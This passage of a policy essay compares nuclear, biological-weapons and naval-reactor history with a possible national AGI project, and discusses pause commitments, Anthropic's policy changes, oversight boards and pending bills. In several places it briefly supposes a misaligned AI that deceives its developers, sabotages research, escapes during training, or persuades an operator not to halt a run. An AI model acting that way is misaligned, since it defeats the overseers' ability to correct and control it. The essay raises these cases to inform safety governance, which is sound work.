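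Later testimony supports Strauss on one point. Andrei Sakharov, who helped to design the Soviet bomb, wrote in his memoirs that nothing would have dissuaded Stalin from building it, and that Soviet leaders would have seen American restraint as a trick or a sign of weakness. But York's case doesn't depend on Soviet goodwill, because the Americans had good reason to expect that they could catch up quickly. Truman could have spent his lead at fairly low risk, but he used it to move further ahead.

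### The missile gap

In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on a rocket that could also carry a warhead to the United States. American analysts soon predicted that the Soviets might have 500 intercontinental missiles by the early 1960s. John F. Kennedy campaigned for president in 1960 on closing this "missile gap".

The gap was in America's favor. In September 1961, after studying satellite photographs, analysts cut their estimate of Soviet launchers to between 10 and 25. The difference in total warheads was much greater. CNDP India's table lists 20,434 American warheads and 1,605 Soviet ones for 1960, a ratio of almost 13 to one. Its American figures are somewhat too high (27,387 for 1962, compared with the Department of Energy's count of 25,540), but correcting them would still leave the United States far ahead.

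The buildup continued after the government learned that the missile gap wasn't real. Kennedy's government deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles, far fewer than the Air Force wanted. The American stockpile peaked at 31,255 warheads in 1967, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the U.S. Nuclear Stockpile 1945-2013*. That year Robert McNamara, the defense secretary, admitted that the country wouldn't have needed so large an arsenal if it had known more about Soviet plans. He said it had been guarding against what the Soviets might build. By then contractors had orders, the Air Force had plans, and no official wanted to be responsible for a real gap later.

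### Multiple warheads

In 1970 the United States began to deploy missiles that could each send several warheads to separate targets. It was years ahead of the Soviet Union in this technology. The missiles were originally meant to get past Soviet missile defenses, and they were also a cheap way to cover more targets. Critics warned that the Soviets would copy them, and in April 1970 the Senate voted 72 to 6 for a resolution urging both countries to suspend deployment.

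Suppose each side has 1,000 missiles in underground silos, and an attacker needs two warheads to be confident of destroying one silo. Destroying all 1,000 silos would take 2,000 single-warhead missiles, twice as many as the attacker has, but only 200 missiles with ten warheads each. If both sides had ten-warhead missiles, whichever struck first could destroy most of the other's missiles and keep most of its own. The United States had less to gain from a world in which both sides had multiple-warhead missiles than its lead suggested, because Soviet missiles were larger and could eventually carry more warheads.

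In 1970, negotiators discussed a ban on missiles with multiple independently targetable warheads (MIRVs). The Americans proposed to ban testing and deployment, with on-site inspections, which the Soviets would not accept. The Soviets proposed to ban production and deployment but allow tests, which would have let them catch up. The 1972 agreement limited launchers but not the number of warheads on each missile. The Soviets tested their own MIRVs in 1973 and soon began deploying them, and by the end of the decade American officials feared for the survival of the Minuteman missile force. Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser during the talks, said in 1974 that he wished he had thought harder about the consequences. The United States had extended its lead for about five years but made itself less safe afterward.

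### Restraint in use and in development

Supporters of a national AI project can find a good precedent in the American nuclear record. The United States had a monopoly on the most destructive weapon in history but did not use it to conquer the Soviet Union, its main rival. Presidents did not let generals decide whether to use the bomb, and no president used it after 1945, even in wars that were going badly.

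Critics can point out that American leaders seldom slowed the development of new weapons, even when their scientists advised it and their lead was large. Benjamin Wilson, a historian at Harvard, describes a Cold War "doctrine of development without deployment", in which experts could oppose deploying a weapon while research on it continued. Matias (2026) writes in *Strange Stability*, a review of Wilson's book, that some of these experts advised the government and argued for arms control in public while working privately for weapons makers. The government later suspended nuclear tests for a time, but that was unusual.

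Both readings are right, but the critics' reading matters more for AI. A bomb in storage is fairly safe, so restraint in use removed most of the danger. A misaligned AI could sabotage research or escape during training and testing. A president with Truman's restraint toward enemies and his attitude to development would avoid using AI against other countries but would not protect anyone from a misaligned AI.

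### How far the nuclear analogy holds

Many people object to using nuclear history as a guide to AI. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, argues that such analogies are misdirecting AI policy. She accepts that they show the danger of giving one person enormous responsibility, as the law does by letting the president alone order a nuclear launch. But a launch could kill millions within half an hour, while a company that releases a model causes harm later and indirectly, when other people misuse it. Nuclear weapons also have no equivalent of a public release. Gibbons wants the government to have more time to deal with the dangers of advanced AI.

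The historian Adam Tooze (2026) makes a different objection in *Chartbook 477 Against historic normalization*. He thinks people choose historical analogies with reassuring endings, such as the nuclear arms race, which everyone knows the world survived. That survival was partly luck, so it proves little about whether the decisions were wise.

A merger would remove part of the difference Gibbons describes. A national project could keep its best models from the public, and the president would have final authority over their use, much as with nuclear weapons. Three other differences would remain.

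Secrecy protected the bomb better than it would protect an AI model. The Joint Chiefs wrote in 1946 that the real secret was industrial know-how more than science. Soviet spies stole designs, but the Soviet Union still had to mine uranium, build reactors and make plutonium, which took years. Someone who stole a model's weights would need only chips to run them. The United States also started its bomb project in secret, while AI companies have published many of their methods and sold access to their models for years.

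Progress in AI is easier to see than nuclear progress in some ways and harder in others. American aircraft detected radioactive debris from the first Soviet test within days, so the United States knew when its monopoly had ended. Fermi and Rabi could propose an agreement without inspectors because a hydrogen bomb test would be hard to hide. Training an AI model produces no fallout to detect, but outsiders can test a model once its developer releases it. This gives them better information about Chinese AI than the CIA ever had about the Soviet bomb, although a state project could keep its best model secret.

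The greatest difference is the danger to the builder. Bravo's designers overlooked a reaction in its fuel, so it exploded with about two and a half times the expected force, and its fallout made Marshall Islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat ill. But even that mistake was limited to one explosion. Once physicists had ruled out igniting the atmosphere, Strauss could plausibly say that the danger came from people. American leaders could believe that building a weapon first made them safer, because it would do nothing until they ordered it to.

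A superintelligence might act against its builders without anyone ordering it to, so officials who understood this would have a stronger reason to slow down than Truman did. They would also be less certain about the danger. Teller and his colleagues could compare the energy a fireball would gain with the energy it would lose, and get an answer before the test. Nobody can yet do a similar calculation for a model that may be deceiving its developers. A president who asked whether it was safe to continue would probably hear conflicting estimates of the risk and a much simpler warning about China.

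## Cases in which states held back

In the decades when it was expanding its nuclear arsenal, the United States gave up biological weapons, stopped testing nuclear weapons for almost three years, and ran its naval reactors under safety rules that made its submarines somewhat slower. These cases are some of the best historical evidence that the leaders of a national AGI project might choose caution.

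### Nixon and biological weapons

By 1969 the United States had spent 25 years developing biological weapons, and the work was succeeding. In trials over the Pacific in the 1960s, aircraft sprayed germs that infected monkeys on boats miles downwind. On November 25, 1969, President Nixon renounced "any form of deadly biological weapons that either kill or incapacitate". He added toxins in February 1970. Over the next three years the country destroyed its entire stockpile, according to Issues in Science and Technology's *Biological warfare*, though it continued research on defenses.

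Defense Secretary Melvin Laird had asked for a review that spring. Nixon gave the question to Henry Kissinger, who ran into the biologist Matthew Meselson, a Harvard colleague, at an airport. The Nixon Foundation's *The Biological Weapons Convention Yet Another Nixon Legacy* (2012) recounts that Meselson had already encouraged more than 5,000 scientists to sign a petition against developing biological weapons. He argued that a country with nuclear weapons did not need biological ones, and that the American program was creating a threat to the United States because poorer countries that could never afford a nuclear arsenal might copy its weapons cheaply. Nixon's science advisers also recommended ending the program.

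The Joint Chiefs of Staff would have preferred to keep some offensive biological capability, but few commanders wanted these weapons. Germs take days to make soldiers ill, drift with the wind and can infect the army that releases them. The United States could still answer a biological attack with nuclear weapons, and Nixon let the military keep its chemical weapons, along with the tear gas and herbicides it was using in Vietnam.

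The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned the development, production and storage of biological weapons but did not provide for inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and the next year set up Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organization that hid a much larger weapons program, which eventually employed tens of thousands of people. Ken Alibek, one of the program's senior scientists, later wrote that he and his colleagues had not believed Nixon and assumed the Americans were hiding their work. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat, and the program continued.

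American restraint on biological weapons neither reassured the Soviet Union nor persuaded it to stop. It did the United States little harm, because American security had never depended on those weapons. But a country that stopped short of superintelligence while its rival secretly went ahead might have nothing stronger to rely on.

### The nuclear test moratorium

President Eisenhower had been interested in pausing nuclear testing since at least 1954, when he complained that everybody seemed to think Americans were "skunks, saber-rattlers and warmongers". But he was reluctant to oppose the Atomic Energy Commission, which wanted to keep testing. The National Security Archive credits much of the change in 1958 to his new Science Advisory Committee, which gave him technical arguments of his own.

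The Soviet Union moved first, announcing on March 31, 1958, that it would stop nuclear testing if the United States and Britain did too. The timing suited it, because it had just finished a series of tests and the Americans were about to begin one. McDonnell (2023), in *Working with the Adversary*, describes how Eisenhower's advisers disagreed about who would gain from a pause. The Pentagon accepted that the United States was ahead and that further testing would probably narrow the gap, but it still thought a pause would hurt because the laboratories would have to abandon some of their programs. James Killian, the president's science adviser, thought a pause would favor the United States because it was ahead. Eisenhower sided with Killian in August and set October 31 as the start of the pause.

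Both countries then hurried to test as much as they could. Eisenhower had already added tests to the American spring and summer series in case he decided on a pause. The Soviets carried out 17 tests in September and October, and two more on November 1 and 3, after the American deadline. Eisenhower chose to ignore the late tests, partly because he thought there had been "more testing than thinking". An AI project that announced a pause in advance might set off a similar rush, with developers starting their largest training runs just before the deadline.

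The moratorium had no inspectors, so each country relied on its own instruments while diplomats in Geneva negotiated a permanent ban. At first American scientists expected seismographs to detect underground explosions as small as about five kilotons. In January 1959, after studying the last American tests, Killian told Eisenhower that the threshold was closer to 20 kilotons, more than the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. The United States then wanted many more monitoring stations and inspections on Soviet territory. The Soviets feared that inspectors would discover how far they had exaggerated their arsenal, according to the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*. At the Vienna summit in June 1961, Nikita Khrushchev would accept no more than three inspections a year.

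The moratorium continued after it formally expired at the end of 1959, after the Soviets shot down an American U-2 spy plane over their territory in 1960, and after a change of president. But support for it weakened. Two days after John F. Kennedy's election, a member of the Atomic Energy Commission called in a speech for underground tests to resume soon. In April 1961, American intelligence agencies judged it unlikely that the Soviets had cheated. A month later, a White House aide wrote that the main military argument for testing was the growing risk that the Soviets would cheat. After the Vienna summit, Kennedy told congressional leaders that the question was how to break off the talks so that the Soviets would seem responsible.

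On August 30, 1961, the Soviets announced that they would resume nuclear testing, and they tested a bomb two days later. They set off more than 50 in about two months, including the largest in history, at roughly 50 megatons. The United States followed on September 15 with a series that it had assembled at short notice and couldn't measure well. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) attributes the collapse of the testing moratorium to pressure for testing on both sides. The 1963 treaty banned tests in the air, under water and in space, which each country could detect from outside the other's territory, but allowed underground tests.

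The moratorium lasted 34 months, more than eight times as long as the four-month pause that an AGI project with an eight-month lead might be able to take. That length is encouraging, but the United States wasn't spending its lead, because the Soviets had stopped testing too, just as Germany would have stopped building warships under Churchill's naval holiday. The United States also kept building weapons of existing designs. Its stockpile grew from about 7,300 warheads at the end of 1958 to about 22,200 at the end of 1961, by the Department of Energy's count.

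### Rickover's reactors

Hyman Rickover took charge of the Navy's nuclear power branch in August 1948 and soon also ran the matching program at the Atomic Energy Commission. He kept control for more than 33 years, under eight presidents. In 1982 an executive order, which Congress later wrote into law, gave his successors the same broad authority. According to the U.S. Department of Energy's *The U.S. Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program* (2025), their responsibilities run from research and design to operation and disposal, and include choosing and training the crews.

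Two months after the accident at the Three Mile Island power plant, Admiral Rickover explained his methods to Congress (*Statement of Admiral H. G. Rickover, USN*, 1979). He believed that when several people share responsibility, nobody is responsible. His engineers designed for the worst credible circumstances instead of average ones, and tested each type of reactor on land before the Navy relied on it at sea. He interviewed every officer who applied, required a year's training before anyone operated a ship's reactor, and had each captain write to him regularly about problems. Several times he stopped work to redesign or rebuild equipment, even though this caused delays. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission and a committee of outside experts also reviewed the safety of his ships.

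People often pressed Admiral Hyman Rickover, who ran the U.S. Navy's nuclear propulsion program, to make reactors smaller and lighter. He refused, telling Congress that removing 100 tons of shielding would make a typical submarine only 2 percent lighter but would expose the crew to ten times as much radiation. The Soviet Union accepted more technical risk. Its Alfa-class submarines, which had compact reactors cooled by liquid metal, could exceed 40 knots, faster than any American submarine.

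Rickover could refuse because Congress protected him. The Navy passed him over for promotion to admiral, which would have ended his career had senators not intervened in 1953. He testified that neither the Navy nor the Defense Department had ever supported him as consistently as Congress had. Many people in the Navy and the defense industry despised him, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Hyman Rickover and the Legacy of Naval Nuclear Propulsion*.

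By the end of 2024, the program had operated reactors for more than 7,600 reactor-years and reported that it had never had a reactor accident. If accidents were independent and equally likely in every reactor-year, the highest annual rate *r* that would still leave a 5 percent chance of such a record is given by

(1 − *r*)^7600 = 0.05, so *r* ≈ 0.0004

That is one accident in about 2,500 reactor-years. Even at this rate, the 97 reactors now operating would have only one accident every 26 years. The World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear-Powered Ships* attributes the record to standardized equipment, careful maintenance and good training.

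The early Soviet nuclear submarine program had a much worse safety record. The United States put the first nuclear submarine into service in 1954, and the Soviet Union began building its own the next year. The National Interest's *Russia's First Nuclear Attack Submarine Was a Real Killer* (2017) argues that Soviet designers traded safety for performance. At least five accidents damaged Soviet reactors beyond repair. In 1985 a reactor on the submarine K-431 exploded during refueling, killing ten people. The National Interest's *Chernobyl At Sea* reports that 49 members of the cleanup crew showed symptoms of radiation sickness.

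The contrast between the American and Soviet programs is smaller if one counts sunken submarines. The United States lost the nuclear-powered Thresher in 1963, with 129 people aboard, and the Scorpion in 1968, with 99. Fires or explosions sank the Soviet K-8 in 1970, K-219 in 1986 and Komsomolets in 1989. Investigators thought a leak had probably shut down Thresher's reactor and left the submarine without the power to surface. The Navy later shortened its procedure for restarting a reactor, because a rule meant to protect the reactor could endanger the ship. Rickover's program was very good at preventing the accidents it was responsible for, and an AGI project could similarly handle every danger its rules cover but miss others.

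### Five conditions for restraint

The table compares the three cases with a pause in a national AGI project.

| Condition | Biological weapons | Nuclear tests | Naval reactors | AGI pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Military value of what the state gave up | Low, in most officials' view | Moderate, since weapons production continued | Some speed and compactness | Potentially enormous |
| Cost of delay | Low | Low while the rival also stopped | Low, since the United States led | Possibly the whole lead |
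| Reciprocity | Unnecessary, and the Soviets cheated | Essential | Unnecessary | Unnecessary for a short pause, probably essential for a long one |
| Who held the veto | The president | Either government | Rickover, with support from Congress | The president |
| Whether an accident would hurt the builder | Yes | Slowly, through fallout | Yes, starting with the crew | Yes, and perhaps everyone else |

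The clearest similarity between an AGI project and these cases is the danger to the builder. That danger gives the project's leaders a strong reason for caution, but Soviet leaders had the same reason and continued with both anthrax and risky reactors. They could hide the accidents from the public, and they were trying to catch up with the United States in submarines. The leaders of a secret American project might do the same if they believed that China was about to overtake them.

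The greatest difference between these cases and AGI is military value. Nixon gave up biological weapons, which his generals could do without, and Eisenhower suspended nuclear tests when the United States already had thousands of warheads. Officials who expected superintelligence to be decisive would see it as more like the hydrogen bomb, which Truman chose to develop.

A president would also hold the veto, as in the biological weapons decision. This can help because one person can overrule several agencies, but Eisenhower waited four years before overruling the Atomic Energy Commission on testing. Rickover's authority was more durable than a president's preference. War on the Rocks' *Who is the Admiral Rickover of Naval Artificial Intelligence?* proposes a naval AI organization modeled on Rickover's, but a director like him would need allies in Congress willing to defend delays.

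Whether countries reciprocated restraint would depend on what each could see of the other's work. RAND suggests that a system like the one for nuclear technology might suit AI that poses a serious risk of broad harm, requires substantial resources to acquire and use, and relies on physical assets that governments can monitor. Large data centers fit that description fairly well, but the moratorium weakened partly because American officials feared cheating even without evidence of it.

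Of these cases, only Rickover's program kept developing the technology while working steadily to make it safer. It was also fast, taking a submarine to sea in less than seven years. His precautions usually made a better warship, since a submarine with a broken reactor is useless in battle. A national AGI project might likewise accept alignment work that made its models more reliable. A four-month halt to study whether a model was deceiving its developers would be harder to defend to the agencies waiting for a better model.

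Rickover's engineers also knew what a reactor accident was and could test a prototype on land under the strains a reactor would face at sea, while AI researchers have no equally dependable test for deception.

### Which cases people remember

Counting famous examples cannot show how often states hold back, because the ships, missiles and wars that arms races produce are much more visible than an archived decision not to build a weapon. Few people have heard of Project Pluto, for example, an American plan for a nuclear-powered cruise missile that would have spread radioactivity along its path. The United States tested the engine successfully on the ground but canceled the missile in 1964.

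A list of well-known arms races could badly understate how often states hold back. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that governments faced 100 choices about dangerous technologies, raced in 40 and held back in 60. If historians remembered 90 percent of the races and 10 percent of the cases of restraint, they would know of 36 races and six cases of restraint, and restraint would seem to happen 14 percent of the time instead of 60 percent.

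Choosing cases because a state held back creates the opposite error. McDonnell partly avoids this by studying one success, one failure, and the moratorium, which was both. But he considered only American attempts to cooperate with a rival on nuclear risks, so Nixon's decision on biological weapons and Rickover's refusal to cut shielding would not have qualified. He also chose cases with plenty of documents, which tends to favor negotiations between governments over decisions an agency made quietly on its own.

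It is also hard to say what counts as restraint. Pluto was dangerous and provocative, but by 1964 ballistic missiles could do its job better, so canceling it may have been simple good sense. Accident records are also hard to interpret. Cox (2018), in *U.S. Navy Non-Combat Submarine Losses and Major Accidents*, warns that any list of losses skews perception unless readers compare it with the several thousand patrols that ended safely. Nobody has a comparable total for decisions about dangerous technology.

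## Rules that could commit a national project to slow down

Governments have seldom given up a lead in a technology they thought decisive. A supporter of a national project could answer that the project would use its lead for safety if Congress and the project's founders wrote rules setting the conditions for a pause before anyone had a reason to avoid one.

### Why a promise to pause is hard to keep

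At the start of the project, officials would give up almost nothing by promising to pause. They would have to keep that promise when the project had a dangerous but very useful model and a rival close behind.

Suppose the founders see a 10 percent chance that they will ever have to pause. They value the safety they would gain at 60 and the lead they would lose at 100. The promise then has an expected cost of 0.1 × (100 − 60) = 4, so it is worth making if it wins more than that in support from Congress and worried researchers. Two years later, tests show that the model is dangerous. The founders already have the support, and keeping the promise would now cost them 40. In general, they will keep it only if

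*B* + *P* ≥ *C*

where *B* is the safety benefit as they see it, *P* is the penalty for breaking the promise and *C* is the cost of the pause. In this example, the penalty would have to be at least 40. The numbers are invented, but a promise without a penalty binds only people who would have paused anyway.

### Anthropic's pause commitment

In September 2023, Anthropic promised in its Responsible Scaling Policy to stop training or delay releasing more capable models if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place first. It withdrew that promise on February 24, 2026. Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the promise always had an exception, which at first covered only an extreme emergency. From the policy's second version on, Anthropic could lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass the same danger threshold without equivalent safeguards.

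Anthropic dropped the promise mainly because of competition. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if one developer paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. The company admitted that this situation had not yet arisen. One executive said it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

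Anthropic (2026) also found that its thresholds were much vaguer in practice than on paper. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high. Laboratory trials took so long that stronger models were available before the trials ended. Some safeguards that later thresholds would require, such as security against the most capable states, might be impossible for one company to achieve. Williams and Freund add that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because the declaration could trigger a pause.

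Critics replied that people had relied on the promise. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz welcomes the company's honesty but expects "you should see one of the other guys" to become an excuse for almost any risk. He quotes Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, as saying Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy was binding. Habryka thought the old policy was unworkable and agreed with abandoning it, but he wanted to hold Anthropic accountable for breaking its word. Williams and Freund came to see the change more favorably, because they had never thought a pause was likely and preferred an honest policy to one the company wouldn't follow.

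The promise was weak because the people it bound could rewrite it, and the only penalty for dropping it was damage to Anthropic's reputation. The company's chief executive and another senior employee propose changes, and its board approves them after consulting a trust that the company set up. Anthropic had issued three further versions by the end of May.

The new policy also commits Anthropic to delay development if it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It would delay as needed to contain catastrophic risk, until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. A merged project would be more likely than Anthropic to meet this condition, because it would have no American competitor. But Anthropic decides for itself whether its lead is significant. Estimates of the American lead in July 2026 ran from zero to six months, so a project director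 reluctant to pause could easily choose an estimate under which the policy didn't require it.

Nine months after dropping its commitment, Anthropic slowed down anyway. According to Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model* (2026), Amodei said on November 30 that the company had put off the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. CNN's *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) instead describes a pause in general releases. The delay shows that a developer can pause without a binding rule. But six weeks is only about a third of a four-month pause, and Anthropic's shares rose on the news, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). The delay also came less than two weeks after the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026)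 announced a public statement accusing the company of racing to build self-improving AI. More than 1,000 people had signed the statement by November 24, according to *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). Public criticism may have given Anthropic a reason to delay, but it would have less effect on a secret project.

### Seven safeguards

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* proposes seven safeguards for a government project. The last column of the table is based on who would have authority over each safeguard.

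| Safeguard | Failure it should prevent | Who could override it |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory reports and protected dissent | Leaders don't hear about a danger that technical staff have noticed | Managers who ignore or bury a report |
| Pause thresholds and checkpoints | Training continues because nobody has to decide whether it should | Whoever can redefine the thresholds |
| A board with binding authority | The people building the model approve their own risks | A president who replaces its members, or Congress |
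| Internal auditors and a separate risk team | Those who want to continue also estimate the danger | A director who disregards their findings |
| A separate intelligence division | Exaggerated reports about China justify haste | A president who prefers another agency's estimate |
| A project to develop verification technology | An agreement fails because nobody can check it | Congress, by cutting its funds |
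| Limits on automated research | AI systems work faster than people can supervise | The board, if it raises the limits |

#### Thresholds and checkpoints

A merged project could set one standard for pausing without worrying that a less careful American company would ignore it. It would still have Anthropic's trouble with ambiguous tests. The paper's best answer is to make those who want to proceed prove that the next step is safe, whereas in most organizations the doubters have to persuade everyone else to stop. Before training a model, using it internally or giving it more access, technical teams would have to present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the step is safe. The board would then have to approve the step by a supermajority. If approval took four votes out of five, two doubters could keep the project waiting.

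Any employee could also halt a training run, much as any worker on a Toyota assembly line can pull a cord to stop the line. The employee would have to justify the halt within about an hour, and longer pauses would need approval from more senior people. The person who carries out the halt would have no contact with the model, in case the model tried to talk them out of stopping the run. The president could order a halt too, but the board would have the final say on resuming.

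These rules might be too strict. The paper accepts that nobody can yet write a full safety case for models much more advanced than today's, and concludes that pauses will probably be necessary. If the research needed to write one took three years and the lead was six months, following the rules would mean letting China overtake the project. Officials would have a very strong reason to abandon the rules. A rule that reserved a fixed part of the lead for safety work, such as four months, would protect against fewer dangers but be easier to keep.

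#### Evaluators with a veto

The paper proposes a civilian board of technical experts, including members from independent groups such as the evaluation nonprofit METR. An act of Congress would give the board power over large training runs and the internal use of new models. The paper compares two existing bodies. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board can inspect nuclear weapons sites, and the Energy Department must answer its recommendations but can reject them. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission can make binding rules for civilian reactors. An AGI board would also need the power to make binding rules.

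Even that might not protect it from the president. Donald Trump dismissed Christopher Hanson, a member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, in June 2025. A president who wanted a training run to resume could try to dismiss the members of a board that blocked it. Staggered terms and Senate confirmation would slow this down, perhaps enough to protect a pause of a few months.

#### Intelligence and dissent

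Separating intelligence from development would remove one motive for exaggerating China's progress, since a project's managers get more money and their work seems more urgent when China seems close. But the paper suggests putting the new division in the Defense Department, which would have more reasons of its own to oppose a pause than a civilian office would.

The paper recommends handling dissent through a system like the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's, in which a panel of three, ideally from outside the employee's chain of command, reviews a technical objection. The employee can appeal, and can stay anonymous by having a representative argue the case. Such a panel would have given Rotblat somewhere to take his doubts about the atomic bomb. The law might not protect employees who used the panel, though. The federal office that handles whistleblower cases calls protection for dissent channels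 "untested", and to be protected, contractors must report a "substantial and specific danger", which is hard to show when experts disagree about the risk. Congress could instead protect anyone who reasonably believed that speaking up would make a catastrophe less likely.

### What civilian control of atomic energy achieved

Congress has put a national weapons project under civilian control before. The Atomic Energy Act, which Truman signed on August 1, 1946, moved the bomb program from the Army to the Atomic Energy Commission. The president appointed the commission's five civilian members, and the Senate confirmed them. The commission owned the laboratories, the factories and the fissionable material, and a joint committee of Congress oversaw its work.

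Civilian control kept the bombs out of military hands for several years. When the armed forces asked for custody in July 1948, during the Soviet blockade of Berlin, Truman refused. The act also created the General Advisory Committee, a formal channel through which scientists' objections to the hydrogen bomb reached Truman. Szilard's earlier petition apparently never reached him.

The act had weaknesses that a new law could repeat. It let the president order the commission to hand weapons over to the military. It also set up a Military Liaison Committee, which could object to anything the commission did or failed to do. If the secretary of war or the navy agreed with the objection, he could take the dispute to the president. Scientists who thought the commission was moving too fast had no comparable right of appeal. In 1950 Truman overruled the three commissioners who opposed the hydrogen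 bomb. The next year, during the Korean War, he transferred nuclear cores for nine bombs to the Air Force, and by the end of the 1950s the military held most of the stockpile.

Civilian control did even less to slow development, because the commission's job was to build weapons. The commission also both promoted civilian nuclear power and regulated its safety. That conflict led Congress to break up the commission in 1974 and create the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. A civilian AGI agency that both built the models and judged their safety would have the same conflict, which is a good reason to keep the board separate from the project.

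### The bills before Congress

As of early December 2026, Congress was considering three major proposals for regulating frontier AI but had enacted none. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

| Proposal | Who would test models | Power over release | Power over pace |
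|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | The commerce secretary could block a release | CAISI could limit how fast capabilities grow |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organizations | Developers would need approval | No direct limit |
| FRONTIER Act | Independent organizations | The government could block dangerous models, but without binding federal safety standards | No direct limit |

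The SAFE AI Act is the most directly relevant to spending a lead on safety. Under it, CAISI could limit a company's rate of progress, or the chips and other inputs behind it, and require enough human oversight to rule out fully automated AI research. CAISI's evaluators would also test models before companies used them internally. But the bill has only one Republican sponsor, and most of its measures, apart from emergency orders to halt, would take 18 months to start. If Congress passed it in early 2027, those measures would begin in the second half of 2028, by which time Aschenbrenner expected a national project to exist.

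All three proposals target companies and would be much weaker if the government became the developer. The commerce secretary could order a company to stop, but an order to another federal agency would hold only as long as the president supported it. The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for unintended harm their models do to others, but people can sue the federal government only where it has consented. A president would have less control over independent testers, but a secret project could deny them clearances. The rules would weaken less if the project were a joint venture whose private partners remained legally responsible for the models.

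Congress could bind a government project more firmly through its budget. It could forbid spending on any training run above a certain size until the board approved the run, and officials who ignored the ban would be breaking the law. Rickover's authority lasted partly because Congress defended it. But members who had funded a project to beat China might be the first to vote to lift the restriction.

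### If the project outgrows its overseers

All of these safeguards depend on the project's leaders obeying people with less power than they have. If the project built a system that could outplan the board, mislead auditors and defeat any rival, its leaders could ignore a veto, and the board could do little to stop them. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* treats an attempted takeover from inside as a scenario to plan for, with an emergency shutdown or military intervention as possible responses. Neither would help much if the president were ignoring the rules, because the armed forces answer to the president.

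An agreement with China would add an enforcer whom the president couldn't dismiss. If both countries paused and the United States secretly resumed, China could penalize it by resuming too once it found out. The agreement would also reduce the loss from pausing. In the earlier example, officials lost 100 by pausing, mainly because China kept working. If a Chinese pause cut that loss to 40, pausing would be worthwhile even without a penalty. China would have its own reason to watch for cheating, and so would allied governments that feared either country's AI.

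Such an agreement works only while China can still respond by resuming training. A project about to gain a decisive advantage would have little to fear from a rival that resumed too late, so the agreement would have to start before then. For the same reason, the short American lead of 2026 would make Chinese enforcement more credible, although it also makes the United States more likely to lose its lead if it pauses alone.

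Both sides would also need a way to detect violations. Inspectors visiting a data center would find no physical trace of what its chips had computed, so the paper proposes devices in the chips that could monitor or block forbidden training. It cites an estimate that convincing prototypes would take about 18 months of concentrated work. It also suggests developing them with other countries, much as the United States and the Soviet Union jointly tested ways to measure nuclear explosions in 1988. If a national project began this work only when it needed a pause, it would probably use up its lead before the devices were ready.
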